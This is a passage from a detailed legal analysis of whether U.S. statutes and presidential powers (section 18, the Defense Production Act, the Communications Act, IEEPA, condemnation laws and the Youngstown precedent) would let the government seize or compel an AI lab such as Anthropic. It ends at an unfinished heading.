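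The government has the better argument that section 18 covers a finished model on a drive, but its argument is weaker for other things it might want. Most customers send requests to a model running on the lab's servers rather than receiving its weights. That is a service, and section 18 does not mention services or the labor of researchers who improve the model. The Defense Production Act defines materials to include technical information, and a lab would point out that Congress never added similar words to section 18.

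The military could probably demand a copy of the current weights. Continued access, maintenance and the next generation of models would be harder to describe as articles, although the government might order a future model delivered on a drive and leave the lab to work out how to build it.

### Whose facility is a rented data center?

The phrase "of such person" in section 18 also complicates a seizure, because Anthropic runs mostly on other companies' machines. A lab would argue that the phrase covers only facilities it owns. The better reading also includes facilities it operates, because section 18 lets the president send orders to anyone "operating" a facility, and "such person" refers back to that operator.

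The broader reading still leaves out much of the computing. SpaceX's stock prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements of May 2026 that give Anthropic access to capacity at SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centers. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus II. Anthropic is a customer at these data centers and does not operate them.

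Other arrangements split ownership further. Forkast describes a financing vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, five companies have raised about $15.2 billion in loans to build data center capacity for Anthropic, with Google offering conditional support if Fluidstack, a tenant, stops paying rent. One building could involve a landlord, a tenant, lenders, a chip owner and a lab that uses the chips. If the lab failed to fill an order, section 18 would not give the president a claim against the others.

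Anthropic has also looked for sites it would run itself. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, citing The Information and Reuters, describes more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over a gigawatt of capacity. These agreements would give the company direct control of its facilities. Section 18 would probably cover such a site even though someone else owned the land. The arrangements in Anthropic's October prospectus are harder to classify because outside partners will manage the buildings while Anthropic runs its models inside them.

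The government could separately order computing time from Amazon or SpaceX. But if the supplier filled the order, the president would have no ground for seizing anything. Computing time is also a service, so the order would raise the same dispute over "articles or materials".

A lab that trains its models on rented machines might go further and argue that officials could not send it an order because it operates no facility capable of producing a model. That argument is difficult to make because the definition in the U.S. Code counts a facility that is already "producing or furnishing" the goods. An office from which engineers supply the military with finished models arguably qualifies. The president could then take the office, but the weights and the machines that run them might be in buildings he could not take. These arguments would be much weaker for Google, which has its own data centers.

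### When war has begun or is imminent

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, 10 U.S.C. 4882, gives the president a faster power "in time of war or when war is imminent." Through the head of any department, the president may order necessary products or materials from a company that makes or could make them. The company must put that order ahead of its other business. If it refuses to prioritize the order, fill it, or sell at a price the department considers reasonable, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and pay rent.

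Section 4882 has no $25 million threshold and requires neither notice to committees nor a waiting period. A president could place a $200 million order and seize the plant the same day if the company refused. The statute also refers to a person or industry "owning or operating" the plant, so a lab could not defeat a seizure merely by showing that it rented the building.

In other respects section 4882 suits an AI lab less well than section 18 does. It covers a "plant" and doesn't mention other facilities. The plant must be equipped to manufacture "arms or ammunition, parts thereof, or necessary supplies for the armed forces," or be readily convertible to that purpose. Military planners who rely on Claude could reasonably call it a necessary supply, but it is more doubtful that an office where people write software is a plant equipped to manufacture. The department head's opinion carries weight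 on whether a plant could be converted, but it can't settle whether an office counts as a plant.

The seizure clause of section 4882 also requires a refusal, so a lab that worked on the order in good faith but delivered late would have a defense that is not available under section 18. However, a separate clause of section 4882 punishes anyone who "fails to comply."

Section 4882 most naturally applies to Order C, which the president signs during an armed attack, because nobody could seriously dispute that war had begun or was imminent. Even then, he would have to place an order with the company and be refused before he could seize it under the statute. If he skipped those steps, he would have to rely on his constitutional powers, even though the statute could have authorized the seizure within a day.

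In a crisis short of an attack, the parties would argue about whether war was imminent. Section 4882 does not define "imminent" or require Congress to declare war. Courts would probably defer heavily to the president's judgment, as they did when companies challenged the communications takeovers of 1918.

### Radio stations and wires

On 16 July 1918 Congress authorized the president to take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems for the rest of the First World War. Six days later Woodrow Wilson proclaimed that he was taking possession of every telephone and telegraph system in the country, effective at midnight on 31 July, and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge. The authorization and the proclamation both appear in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). The companies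 kept their managers and could still pay dividends, much like the steel companies 34 years later.

Wilson added the undersea cables on 2 November 1918, nine days before the armistice. A federal court in New York declined to examine why he needed them. In a separate case about the telephone system, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a claim that the president had abused his discretion in using a power Congress had granted. *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, published by CERL, a University of Pennsylvania center on ethics and law, calls these decisions enormously deferential and warns that they come from the age of the telegraph. The decisions also concerned whether a president had used a granted power wisely, whereas a lab would argue that Congress had not granted power over its kind of property.

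The 1918 authority expired, but Congress put similar powers into section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). That section treats radio and wire communication differently.

Under subsection (c), on radio, the president need only proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency." He may then close a radio station or have a government department use or control it, with compensation for the owner. The same subsection covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added that language in 1951 to deal with signals that an enemy could use to navigate. A data center does not fit this definition. Its computers give off faint signals in that range, but they are not suitable as navigational aids.

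Subsection (d), on wires, is more relevant to an AI lab but harder to trigger, because the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. He may then have a department use or control "any facility or station for wire communication." Congress added this power in January 1942. In June 1941, the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941) had concluded that a statute let the president take over radio stations but that no comparable statute covered cables. That December, after Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce explained that the army and navy might need particular lines and have no time to negotiate for them, but that no agency planned to take over communications systems in general.

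The power over wires ends no later than six months after the war or threat is over. Congress may end it sooner by a concurrent resolution, which passes both houses but does not go to the president. The committee noted in 1941 that this provision followed the Lend-Lease Act and other recent statutes. The provision is probably invalid after *Chadha*, so Congress would need an ordinary law to end a takeover early.

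Jurist's *No Congressional Approval Needed* describes section 706 as an almost unchecked power and says that no president has ever invoked it. The second claim is wrong, because Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on 10 December 1941, and it stayed in force until 1947.

### Does the power over wires reach the internet or a data center?

In 2010, senators who wanted new cybersecurity powers argued that the president could already shut down the internet under the 1934 act. The Senate homeland security committee's report on their bill, quoted in Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, read the act as letting a president take over wire communications and shut down a network. The committee was less sure that he could give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as the operator of an electricity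 plant.

An AI lab would argue that it is like the electricity plant, because it uses networks heavily but its business is building and running models. The government would reply that Congress had more than telephone companies in mind. The 1941 House report cited thousands of miles of wire owned by companies "engaged in other businesses" as a reason for the new power. A lab's private fiber lines between data centers would fit that description quite well.

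It is harder to say whether the Communications Act covers the servers. The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission. A data center that runs Claude receives requests by wire and sends back answers, so the government could call the whole building a communications facility. But the building mostly computes the answers, and transmission is incidental to that work. On the government's reading, almost any business with a website would operate a facility for wire communication, and a president who proclaimed a threat of war could take control of most of the economy. A court would probably hold that the Act covers only the network equipment.

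Even a president who won that argument would gain only the use or control of a facility. Section 606 does not let the president demand a new model or take over the lab's other operations, so it is a poor tool for seizing a company. It might work better for cutting a lab off from its customers, since subsection (d) also lets the president close a wire facility and remove its equipment.

The president decides what compensation is fair and sends the figure to Congress for an appropriation. An owner who rejects the figure initially receives 75 percent of it and must sue for the rest.

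### Condemning land and taking control shares

The government can also condemn property, which means forcing a sale through a court proceeding. Under 40 U.S.C. 3113, an official whom Congress has authorized to acquire real estate may do so by condemnation. The military departments have their own land statute, 10 U.S.C. 2663, which covers specific purposes such as fortifications and munitions plants and allows immediate possession when the country is at war or war is imminent.

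If Congress authorized the purchase of a site, officials might use these laws to obtain a data center's land and building. The laws cover real estate, not model weights, source code or a company's shares. Servers that can be unplugged and removed are probably not real estate either. Because Anthropic rents most of what it uses, the landlord or cloud supplier would lose the building, and Anthropic would lose a lease.

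Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could gain control of Anthropic by taking just two special shares. Under the company's planned share structure, a Class T share would let a trust appoint most of the board, and a Class F share, held by the founders' company, would carry 50.1 percent of the vote. Neither share has a claim on Anthropic's economic value, so Porcaro thinks the government might owe far less for them than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking.

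Porcaro's argument about price is plausible, though he expects shareholders to sue and a court to be skeptical. But he names no statute that authorizes the president to take the shares, and the condemnation laws for land do not. In the steel case, Douglas pointed out that the government's liability depends on authority from Congress. He quoted *United States v. North American Co.*, a 1920 decision in which the Supreme Court said the officer who takes property must have been authorized by Congress or by an official to whom Congress gave the power. Congress could pass a law authorizing the president to take the two shares.

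### Using patents and copyrights without permission

28 U.S.C. 1498 gives the government something close to a compulsory license for intellectual property. If the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, uses a patented invention without the owner's permission, the owner can sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get a court order to stop the use. A similar rule covers copyright. Section 1498 does not require a war, a refused order or notice to Congress.

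Section 1498 also does not require anyone to hand anything over. A patent is a public document, so the government can read it and build the invention. But a lab keeps its model weights secret, and a right to use them without being stopped is of little use to officials who do not have a copy. Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, which are probably the main legal protection for weights. Whether copyright protects weights is uncertain, because a training process sets the numbers rather than a human author.

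But the Pentagon already had a copy of Claude in February 2026. If officials had ignored the contract's two restrictions and kept using it, Anthropic could have sued for copyright infringement, but section 1498 would have limited its remedy to money. A breach of contract claim would probably have led to money as well, since courts rarely order the federal government to perform a contract. The Pentagon might therefore have obtained much of what Hegseth was demanding without seizing anything, at least until the model became outdated and the Pentagon needed a new one from Anthropic.

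## Do the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers reach that far?

Hegseth's threat in February 2026 relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), not section 18. A president planning a takeover might also prefer the DPA because it has no 60-day wait and covers services as well as goods. But Congress let the part that authorized taking property expire in 1953. The surviving part lets the government decide which customers a company serves first, and perhaps on what terms, while the owners continue to run the business.

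### Priority orders and allocation

Title I of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) gives the president two powers he may use when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. He may issue a priority order, which requires a company he finds capable of the work to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of its other work. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he thinks necessary.

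Agencies regularly use the Act to have their orders filled first, including orders for software and IT services, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He considers the broader powers to compel contracts and allocate supplies largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, described the allocation power's wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching," and found that presidents had otherwise barely used the power since Korea.

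The DPA's definitions fit an AI lab better than section 18's do. They cover work needed to develop, produce or use a "critical technology item," and the president decides which technologies are critical. A lab could hardly argue that access to a model on its own servers falls outside the Act because it is a service. President Joe Biden used the Act's separate information-gathering power in Title VII to require AI companies to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, but Rozenshtein thinks the precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all.

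Before controlling the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions on Title I generally, but the statute requires them only for this kind of control. The Pentagon would not need the findings to order Claude for itself, but it might need them to decide which of Anthropic's commercial customers could keep using it.

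A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If a company obeys and keeps other customers waiting as a result, another section protects it from liability to them, even if a court later holds the order invalid.

### Three demands on a lab

The government could most easily defend a demand for a product the lab already sells. If a crisis left Anthropic with too little computing power to serve everyone who wants Claude, a priority order would move the Pentagon's requests ahead of those from banks and software firms. Anthropic would probably have no good legal objection, but priority over other customers was not what the Pentagon lacked in February.

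In January 2026, Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's two restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that dropping the restrictions leaves the product unchanged, because the weights and capabilities stay the same. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of its service, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

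The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic somewhat, because they let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." But Commerce can direct otherwise, so the administration could remove the obstacle itself. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thought that neither side had a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

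Anthropic can answer the allocation argument by pointing to how presidents have used the power. When the government rationed copper, it decided who received the scarce metal and set conditions on what those recipients could make with it. The Pentagon would be using the word "conditions" to free itself, as the recipient, from restrictions the seller had imposed. The text permits that reading, but this use of the power would be quite different from rationing.

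Anthropic would gain little by objecting to weapons work in itself. The DPA bars the government from compelling a private person to help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorizes it. Congress wrote no similar rule for autonomous weapons, and even the existing rule only raises the rank of the official who must approve.

The third possible demand is for a different model, such as a Claude retrained to choose and attack targets with no human involved. This would raise the question of whether the government can use the DPA to make a company produce something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would need to say so clearly and has not. The Commerce regulations partly support him, since by default a company may reject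 an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform.

The government would cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. Retraining Claude fits that definition fairly well. But the definition only determines what kinds of work the Act covers. A court could accept that model development is a covered service and still hold that the president can direct only development that the lab already does for customers.

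Rozenshtein compares retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government was asking for authority that Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger case against a lab, because the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to act, whereas the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure. Still, Anthropic would object, much as Apple did, that the government wanted it to build something contrary to its own product.

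A lab could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that an order to remove the model's restrictions would force the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic selection of content as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument looks stronger for a model's answers to questions than for its control of a weapon, where the government would say it was regulating conduct rather than speech.

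Bullock expected that a lab under a formal order would comply under protest because of the criminal penalties and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. A threat may also succeed without an order. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

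### Why none of this is possession

Even if an order for a retrained model succeeded, the lab's executives would still answer to its board. Section 18 lets the president take a plant when the company refuses an order, while Title I of the DPA lets him prosecute the company or ask a judge to order compliance. An unfilled DPA order would not trigger section 18, so if the order behind Order B was a DPA order, the president has no statutory ground for taking possession.

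The original Act did provide for possession, in Title II. Under section 201, the president could requisition equipment, supplies, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them, and pay just compensation. He first had to find that:

- the national defense needed the property;
- the need was too immediate to allow delay or another source of supply; and
- he had exhausted all other means of obtaining the property on fair and reasonable terms.

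In 1951 Congress amended Title II of the Defense Production Act to let the government condemn real property, including facilities, along with the personal property used there. Title II was one of two seizure laws whose conditions Truman's lawyers admitted they had not met. They called its condemnation procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis.

Title II expired on 30 June 1953. Congress has renewed Title I many times since but has not revived Title II. If Title II were still law, a president could make a respectable case for using it to take a lab's offices and servers, and could at least argue that drives holding model weights were equipment or materials.

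Without Title II, the government's best argument would rest on the word "facilities" in Title I. A president might allocate all of a lab's computing capacity to the Pentagon for a year and argue that the text sets no upper limit. For the owners, this could be nearly as bad as seizure, because the lab's commercial business would stop and its engineers would spend their time on government work.

A court would probably not let the president go further and install an official to run the lab. In 1950 Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, with much stricter conditions on requisition. If allocating a facility included taking it over, presidents would have had no reason to use Title II and meet its conditions. Allocation also leaves the lab's weights, code and contract rights with the company, while Orders A, B and C would transfer control of them.

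Allocating a whole lab would also be expensive. If the Pentagon became Anthropic's only customer, its payments would have to cover the company's computing bills. The stopgap spending law now in force, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars the Pentagon from using the law's funds to start projects that lacked funding in fiscal 2026. Officials would have to fit the purchase into an existing program or ask Congress for more money.

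### Is the Act still in force?

As of 5 December 2026 the DPA is in force, but Title I will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress periodically extends it. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and Title I lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived Title I until 30 January 2026. In December 2025 the annual defense act extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If Hegseth had threatened Anthropic in October 2025, he could not have invoked Title I.

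The current extension, in section 2004 of the same stopgap spending law, moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December and changed nothing else in the Act. The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on 2 September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. In October, after the old expiry date, the administration announced that it would use DPA funding to increase fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

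Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November. Senator Mike Rounds, quoted by Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expected one lasting until February or March. That stopgap would probably extend the DPA, as the last one did, but Congress could leave the DPA out or miss the deadline.

If Title I lapsed, the president could not issue new priority or allocation orders. A lab that had already accepted a compelled contract would probably still have to perform it, because the Act preserves obligations made before a termination. The Act's foreign-investment review has no expiry date, and a lapse would not affect section 18.

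### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring parts of the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026. Nobody had introduced a Senate version by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

For a lab, the most important change in the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a new condition on Title I. The president could use his priority powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. Under current law, he needs only to consider them necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The bill would also stop him from controlling the general civilian distribution of a material for more than a year. He could extend that limit once,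 by up to 180 days, if he justified the extension to Congress.

The emergency condition might restrain a president less than it appears, since he declares national emergencies himself. But he would still have to connect his order to the emergency. Hegseth's complaint in February was about the terms of a contract, and under the bill the administration would have needed to explain what emergency those terms were making worse.

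The bill would also renumber the Act, making the present Title III, on loans and purchases, the new Title II. If it passes, references to "Title II" will need care, because the new title would cover financing production and would not restore the requisition power of 1950.

Supporters have also tried to renew the DPA through the annual defense bill. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment with language from H.R. 7688. The House later adopted an amendment by Representative French Hill, which the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes only as reauthorizing the DPA. The House then passed the defense bill 216–212 with a reauthorization through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate would still have to agree.

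H.R. 7688 will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both houses in November, so another short extension would let them write the next version.

### What declaring an emergency adds

A president might try to avoid the DPA's limits by declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration gives him only the emergency powers that Congress has put in other statutes, and he must specify which of those statutes he is using. A declaration ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

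Some of these statutes allow the government to take property. During a declared emergency, for instance, 46 U.S.C. 56301 lets the secretary of transportation requisition ships owned by American citizens. Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI labs or businesses in general. If the president in Order A declared an emergency and cited nothing else, he would be in the same legal position as before.

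### Do foreign shareholders bring a lab under IEEPA?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which presidents use mainly for sanctions, has the broadest language about property of any emergency statute. The Supreme Court held in 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then block, regulate, or "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest."

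A president could probably describe a foreign threat, such as Chinese attempts to steal model weights. Showing a foreign interest in the lab's property would be harder. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and the Japanese company SoftBank is a major shareholder in OpenAI. The government could argue that any of these stakes is enough.

Its best precedent is *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002). An Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois argued that no foreigner had an interest in its property, because the American corporation owned everything. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that IEEPA covers beneficial interests as well as legal title, and that a group cannot escape the law by incorporating in the United States. A shareholder who expects to profit from a lab's models arguably has a beneficial interest in them.

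The lab would reply that shareholders own shares, not the company's weights or code. The Treasury Department's sanctions practice supports that distinction. When sanctioned people together own at least 50 percent of a company, the Treasury treats the company's property as blocked. If they own less, it ordinarily blocks their shares and lets the company keep operating. The foreign investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are not under sanctions.

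The government's reading would also cover almost every large listed company in the United States, since nearly all have foreign shareholders. That would be a strange result for a law that Congress passed partly to narrow presidential power. A House committee explained in 1977 that IEEPA left out several wartime powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act, including the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. Courts have read "any interest" broadly in cases about financing terrorism, but they would probably hesitate to let a Qatari fund's minority stake put an American company under presidential control.

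### Freezing, directing and confiscating

Even if a foreign stake were enough, the usual IEEPA order, which blocks property, would not give the government a working lab. The owner of blocked property keeps title but cannot use or transfer it without a Treasury license. A blocked lab could not pay its cloud suppliers or serve its customers, so the order would shut it down.

Blocking an American organization's property also raises a Fourth Amendment problem. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where that ruling is binding.

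IEEPA's words "direct and compel" might give a president more power than its authority to block transactions. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA let President Jimmy Carter order American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. The government could argue that a president may likewise compel a lab to transfer its weights to the Pentagon, or to use them as the Pentagon directs. But those assets belonged to Iran and were going back under its agreement with the United States, so Carter was not using IEEPA to take property from Americans and keep it.

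The history of the statute also weighs against the argument. Congress left the power to take title to foreign property out of IEEPA in 1977 and added a limited power to confiscate it in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. The president may use that power only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used the power in March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds in the United States. If "direct and compel" already let the president take foreign property for the government, Congress would not have needed to add this power or limit it.

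Order C comes during an armed attack, so the president would meet the first condition. He could confiscate whatever the attackers owned in the United States, including any shares they held in the lab, but he could not use this power to take the lab's own property, because the lab is an American company that had no part in the attack.

In a declared war, the president could use the Trading with the Enemy Act, which still allows the government to take title to foreign-owned property. In 1942 the government used it to take nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company linked to Germany's IG Farben, and kept control until selling the company in 1965. The seizure gave the government control because foreign interests held almost the whole company. Taking a few foreign investors' minority stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI would not put the government in charge of either.

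## Has Congress refused this power?

Order A would lose most easily in Jackson's third category, where a president acts against the will of Congress. No statute expressly forbids a president to seize an AI lab, but none expressly forbade Truman to seize the steel mills either, and Frankfurter, Jackson, Burton and Clark still concluded that Congress had ruled it out.

Black did not need to ask what Congress had decided. He reasoned mainly that the president could not order the seizure because Congress could have. *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, in Justia's annotated Constitution, notes that Clark and the three dissenters rejected this reasoning. Congress's record mattered to those four justices, as it does to a court using Jackson's categories today.

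Even without a written prohibition, a judge can find that Congress refused a power if Congress considered granting it and declined, or if Congress set procedures for a situation and the judge infers that it meant to exclude other procedures. In Youngstown, Frankfurter relied mainly on a rejected proposal. Jackson, Burton and Clark relied mainly on the procedures Congress had set, although Burton and Clark also cited the rejection.

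### What Congress turned down in 1947

During the Second World War, Congress let the president seize plants to keep labor disputes from stopping war production. His power to make new seizures ended on 31 December 1946, when Truman proclaimed that hostilities were over. Telephone and coal strikes that winter forced Congress to decide whether to replace that power.

In the House, supporters of seizure offered an amendment to the labor bill that became the Taft-Hartley Act. The amendment would have let the president seize any industry facing a cut in production when necessary "to preserve and protect the public health and security." After debate, the House defeated it by more than three to one.

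In the Senate, Robert Taft, who chaired the labor committee, explained why the committee had left seizure out of its bill. If seizure were routinely available, he said, whichever side expected a better deal from the government would stop bargaining. He had considered drafting a bill to seize plants, union funds and trucks, but he did not want to pass such a law until there was an actual emergency. The committee's bill let courts delay a dangerous strike for 80 days, which Taft thought would give Congress enough time to act.

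Truman complained in his veto message that the bill would make him transfer the whole problem to Congress, but Congress overrode the veto. The US Supreme Court's 1952 decision quotes the message in a footnote.

Frankfurter summarized Congress's message to the president as "You may not seize." If the president needed the power, he was to report to Congress and ask for it. These words appear nowhere in the Act, but Frankfurter did not see that as a problem, because the Court had recently treated Taft's explanation as part of the Act's meaning. Many judges today would hesitate to do the same. They give less weight to floor speeches and rejected amendments than Frankfurter did, because they hold that Congress makes law only by passing a text.

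But Frankfurter relied on more than a failed amendment. Congress had enacted a law on the same subject that gave the president a different remedy and required him to return to Congress if that remedy failed. A judge could therefore infer most of the refusal from the structure of the Act, without relying on any of the speeches.

The Senate turned seizure down again just after the Court ruled. On 10 June 1952, Truman told Congress that the two main ways to restart the mills were government operation and a Taft-Hartley injunction, and that Congress could choose either but he could use only the injunction. That day, senators voted 68 to 12 against an amendment by Burnet Maybank that included a formula for government seizure in certain cases, according to *82nd Congress > Senate > Vote 270* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voteview also records a 49 to 30 vote that day to ask Truman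 to use Taft-Hartley immediately. On 11 June, senators voted 54 to 26 against an amendment by Wayne Morse that Voteview describes as a formula for seizing plants "vital to U.S. security."

Morse's amendment seems broad enough to cover an AI lab, but it was a proposal to change a labor law during a steel strike, and only one house voted on it. The votes are more useful against a president who claims he had no time to ask Congress, since the Senate answered Truman within two days.

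### Sixteen statutes, and one captured ship

Frankfurter also counted at least 16 seizure statutes, all of them with limits. One required the government to return a plant within 60 days after it was running efficiently again. Congress often named the agency that would operate the property, and it usually wrote detailed rules for paying the owner. Frankfurter inferred that Congress considered seizure too drastic a power to grant without such safeguards.

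The pattern is good evidence of how Congress thinks about seizure, but it is not a prohibition. A condition in a statute limits the power that the statute grants, but does not by itself bar the president from doing the same thing under another power without meeting the condition. Vinson refused to infer such a bar.

*Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Flying Fish case Clark relied on, is the oldest authority for taking that step. It arose during an undeclared naval war with France, when Congress had prohibited American ships from trading with French territory. President John Adams's administration sent naval captains orders that went further than the act, covering ships leaving French ports as well as ships sailing to them. Captain George Little captured the Flying Fish under those orders in December 1799, and the ship turned out to be Danish.

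Chief Justice Marshall acknowledged that the administration's version would have worked better, because ships could easily evade a law that applied in only one direction. The Court still held Little liable for damages. The act did not expressly prohibit captures of outbound ships. Marshall inferred the prohibition from the act's limited grant of power, even though the matter was military and the president's method served the law's purpose.

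When Clark applied the same reasoning to steel, he noted that the government never explained why it had not used section 18. That route could be very fast. Under an earlier law of the same type, the army served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company in Pennsylvania on 13 September 1918 and seized its plant the same day.

A lab could make the same point about Order A, because a president could find out whether the lab would fill a section 18 order by sending one small enough to avoid the 60-day wait.

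### Hamdan and limits that Congress may set

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) shows that the Court still applies this idea in wartime. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, faced trial before a military commission that President George W. Bush had created by order after the September 11 attacks. The commission's rules allowed it to exclude him from parts of his trial. Congress had required that the rules for commissions match those for courts-martial as far as practicable, and the administration had not shown why it could not comply.

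The justices ruled for Hamdan, five to three. They left open whether a president can set up military commissions on his own authority, but reasoned that even if he can, he may not disregard limits Congress has placed on him in properly exercising its own war powers. The government did not dispute that principle. In a concurrence, Justice Anthony Kennedy put the case in Jackson's third category. Less than four months later, Bush signed a law in which Congress authorized a revised system of commissions, giving him much of what he had first tried to do alone.

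*Hamdan* is useful to a lab because, under it, a president who claims independent power must still obey valid statutory limits. The limits on seizing a company would almost certainly be valid, because Congress has power over interstate commerce and military supply. Congress would find it much harder to justify a law telling a president where to send troops during a battle.

*Hamdan* does not establish that such a limit exists, though. In that case, Congress had written a rule that directly governed the procedure of Bush's military commissions. Section 18, by contrast, sets conditions for a seizure that follows a section 18 order, and the president in Order A has not sent one. The lab would still need the inference from *Little v. Barreme* to apply those conditions to him.

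### The lab's case

The lab would first point to the possession statutes still in force. Each allows possession only under some condition, such as an unfilled order or a proclaimed threat of war, and Order A meets none of these conditions. They would serve little purpose if a president could take the same company in peacetime by declaring it important. Congress has also kept working on these laws since the steel case, as the 1973 waiting period shows.

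The lab would next cite the requisition power in Title II of the Defense Production Act, which Congress let expire in 1953 along with the Act's powers over wages, prices and labor disputes. Congress has never restored the requisition power, although it has reauthorized the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It also widened the Act's definition of national defense in 1994, 2003 and 2009, and has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act's programs since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lab would argue that Congress has chosen to get what the military needs by paying companies and having them fill defense orders first, without taking them over.

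Letting a power expire is weaker evidence that Congress refused it than voting it down. Title II lapsed less than a month before the Korean armistice, and Congress may have thought the emergency was ending. By contrast, after the wartime power expired in 1947, Congress held a debate and a vote. Title II's lapse also removed one of the statutory procedures Jackson had listed, so the government could argue that Congress covers less of the field now than it did in 1952. But the lab could reply, with good reason, that it would be strange if Congress, by taking away a power with strict conditions, had left the president free to use the same power with none.

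Nuclear law offers a further argument that the 1952 opinions did not discuss. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress later allowed private nuclear plants under license. A provision still in force, 42 U.S.C. 2138, lets the government enter and operate those plants, but only after Congress has declared a war or national emergency. So when Congress thought a technology might be too dangerous to leave in private hands, it provided for a takeover by statute and kept for itself the decision to trigger it.

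### What AI bills add

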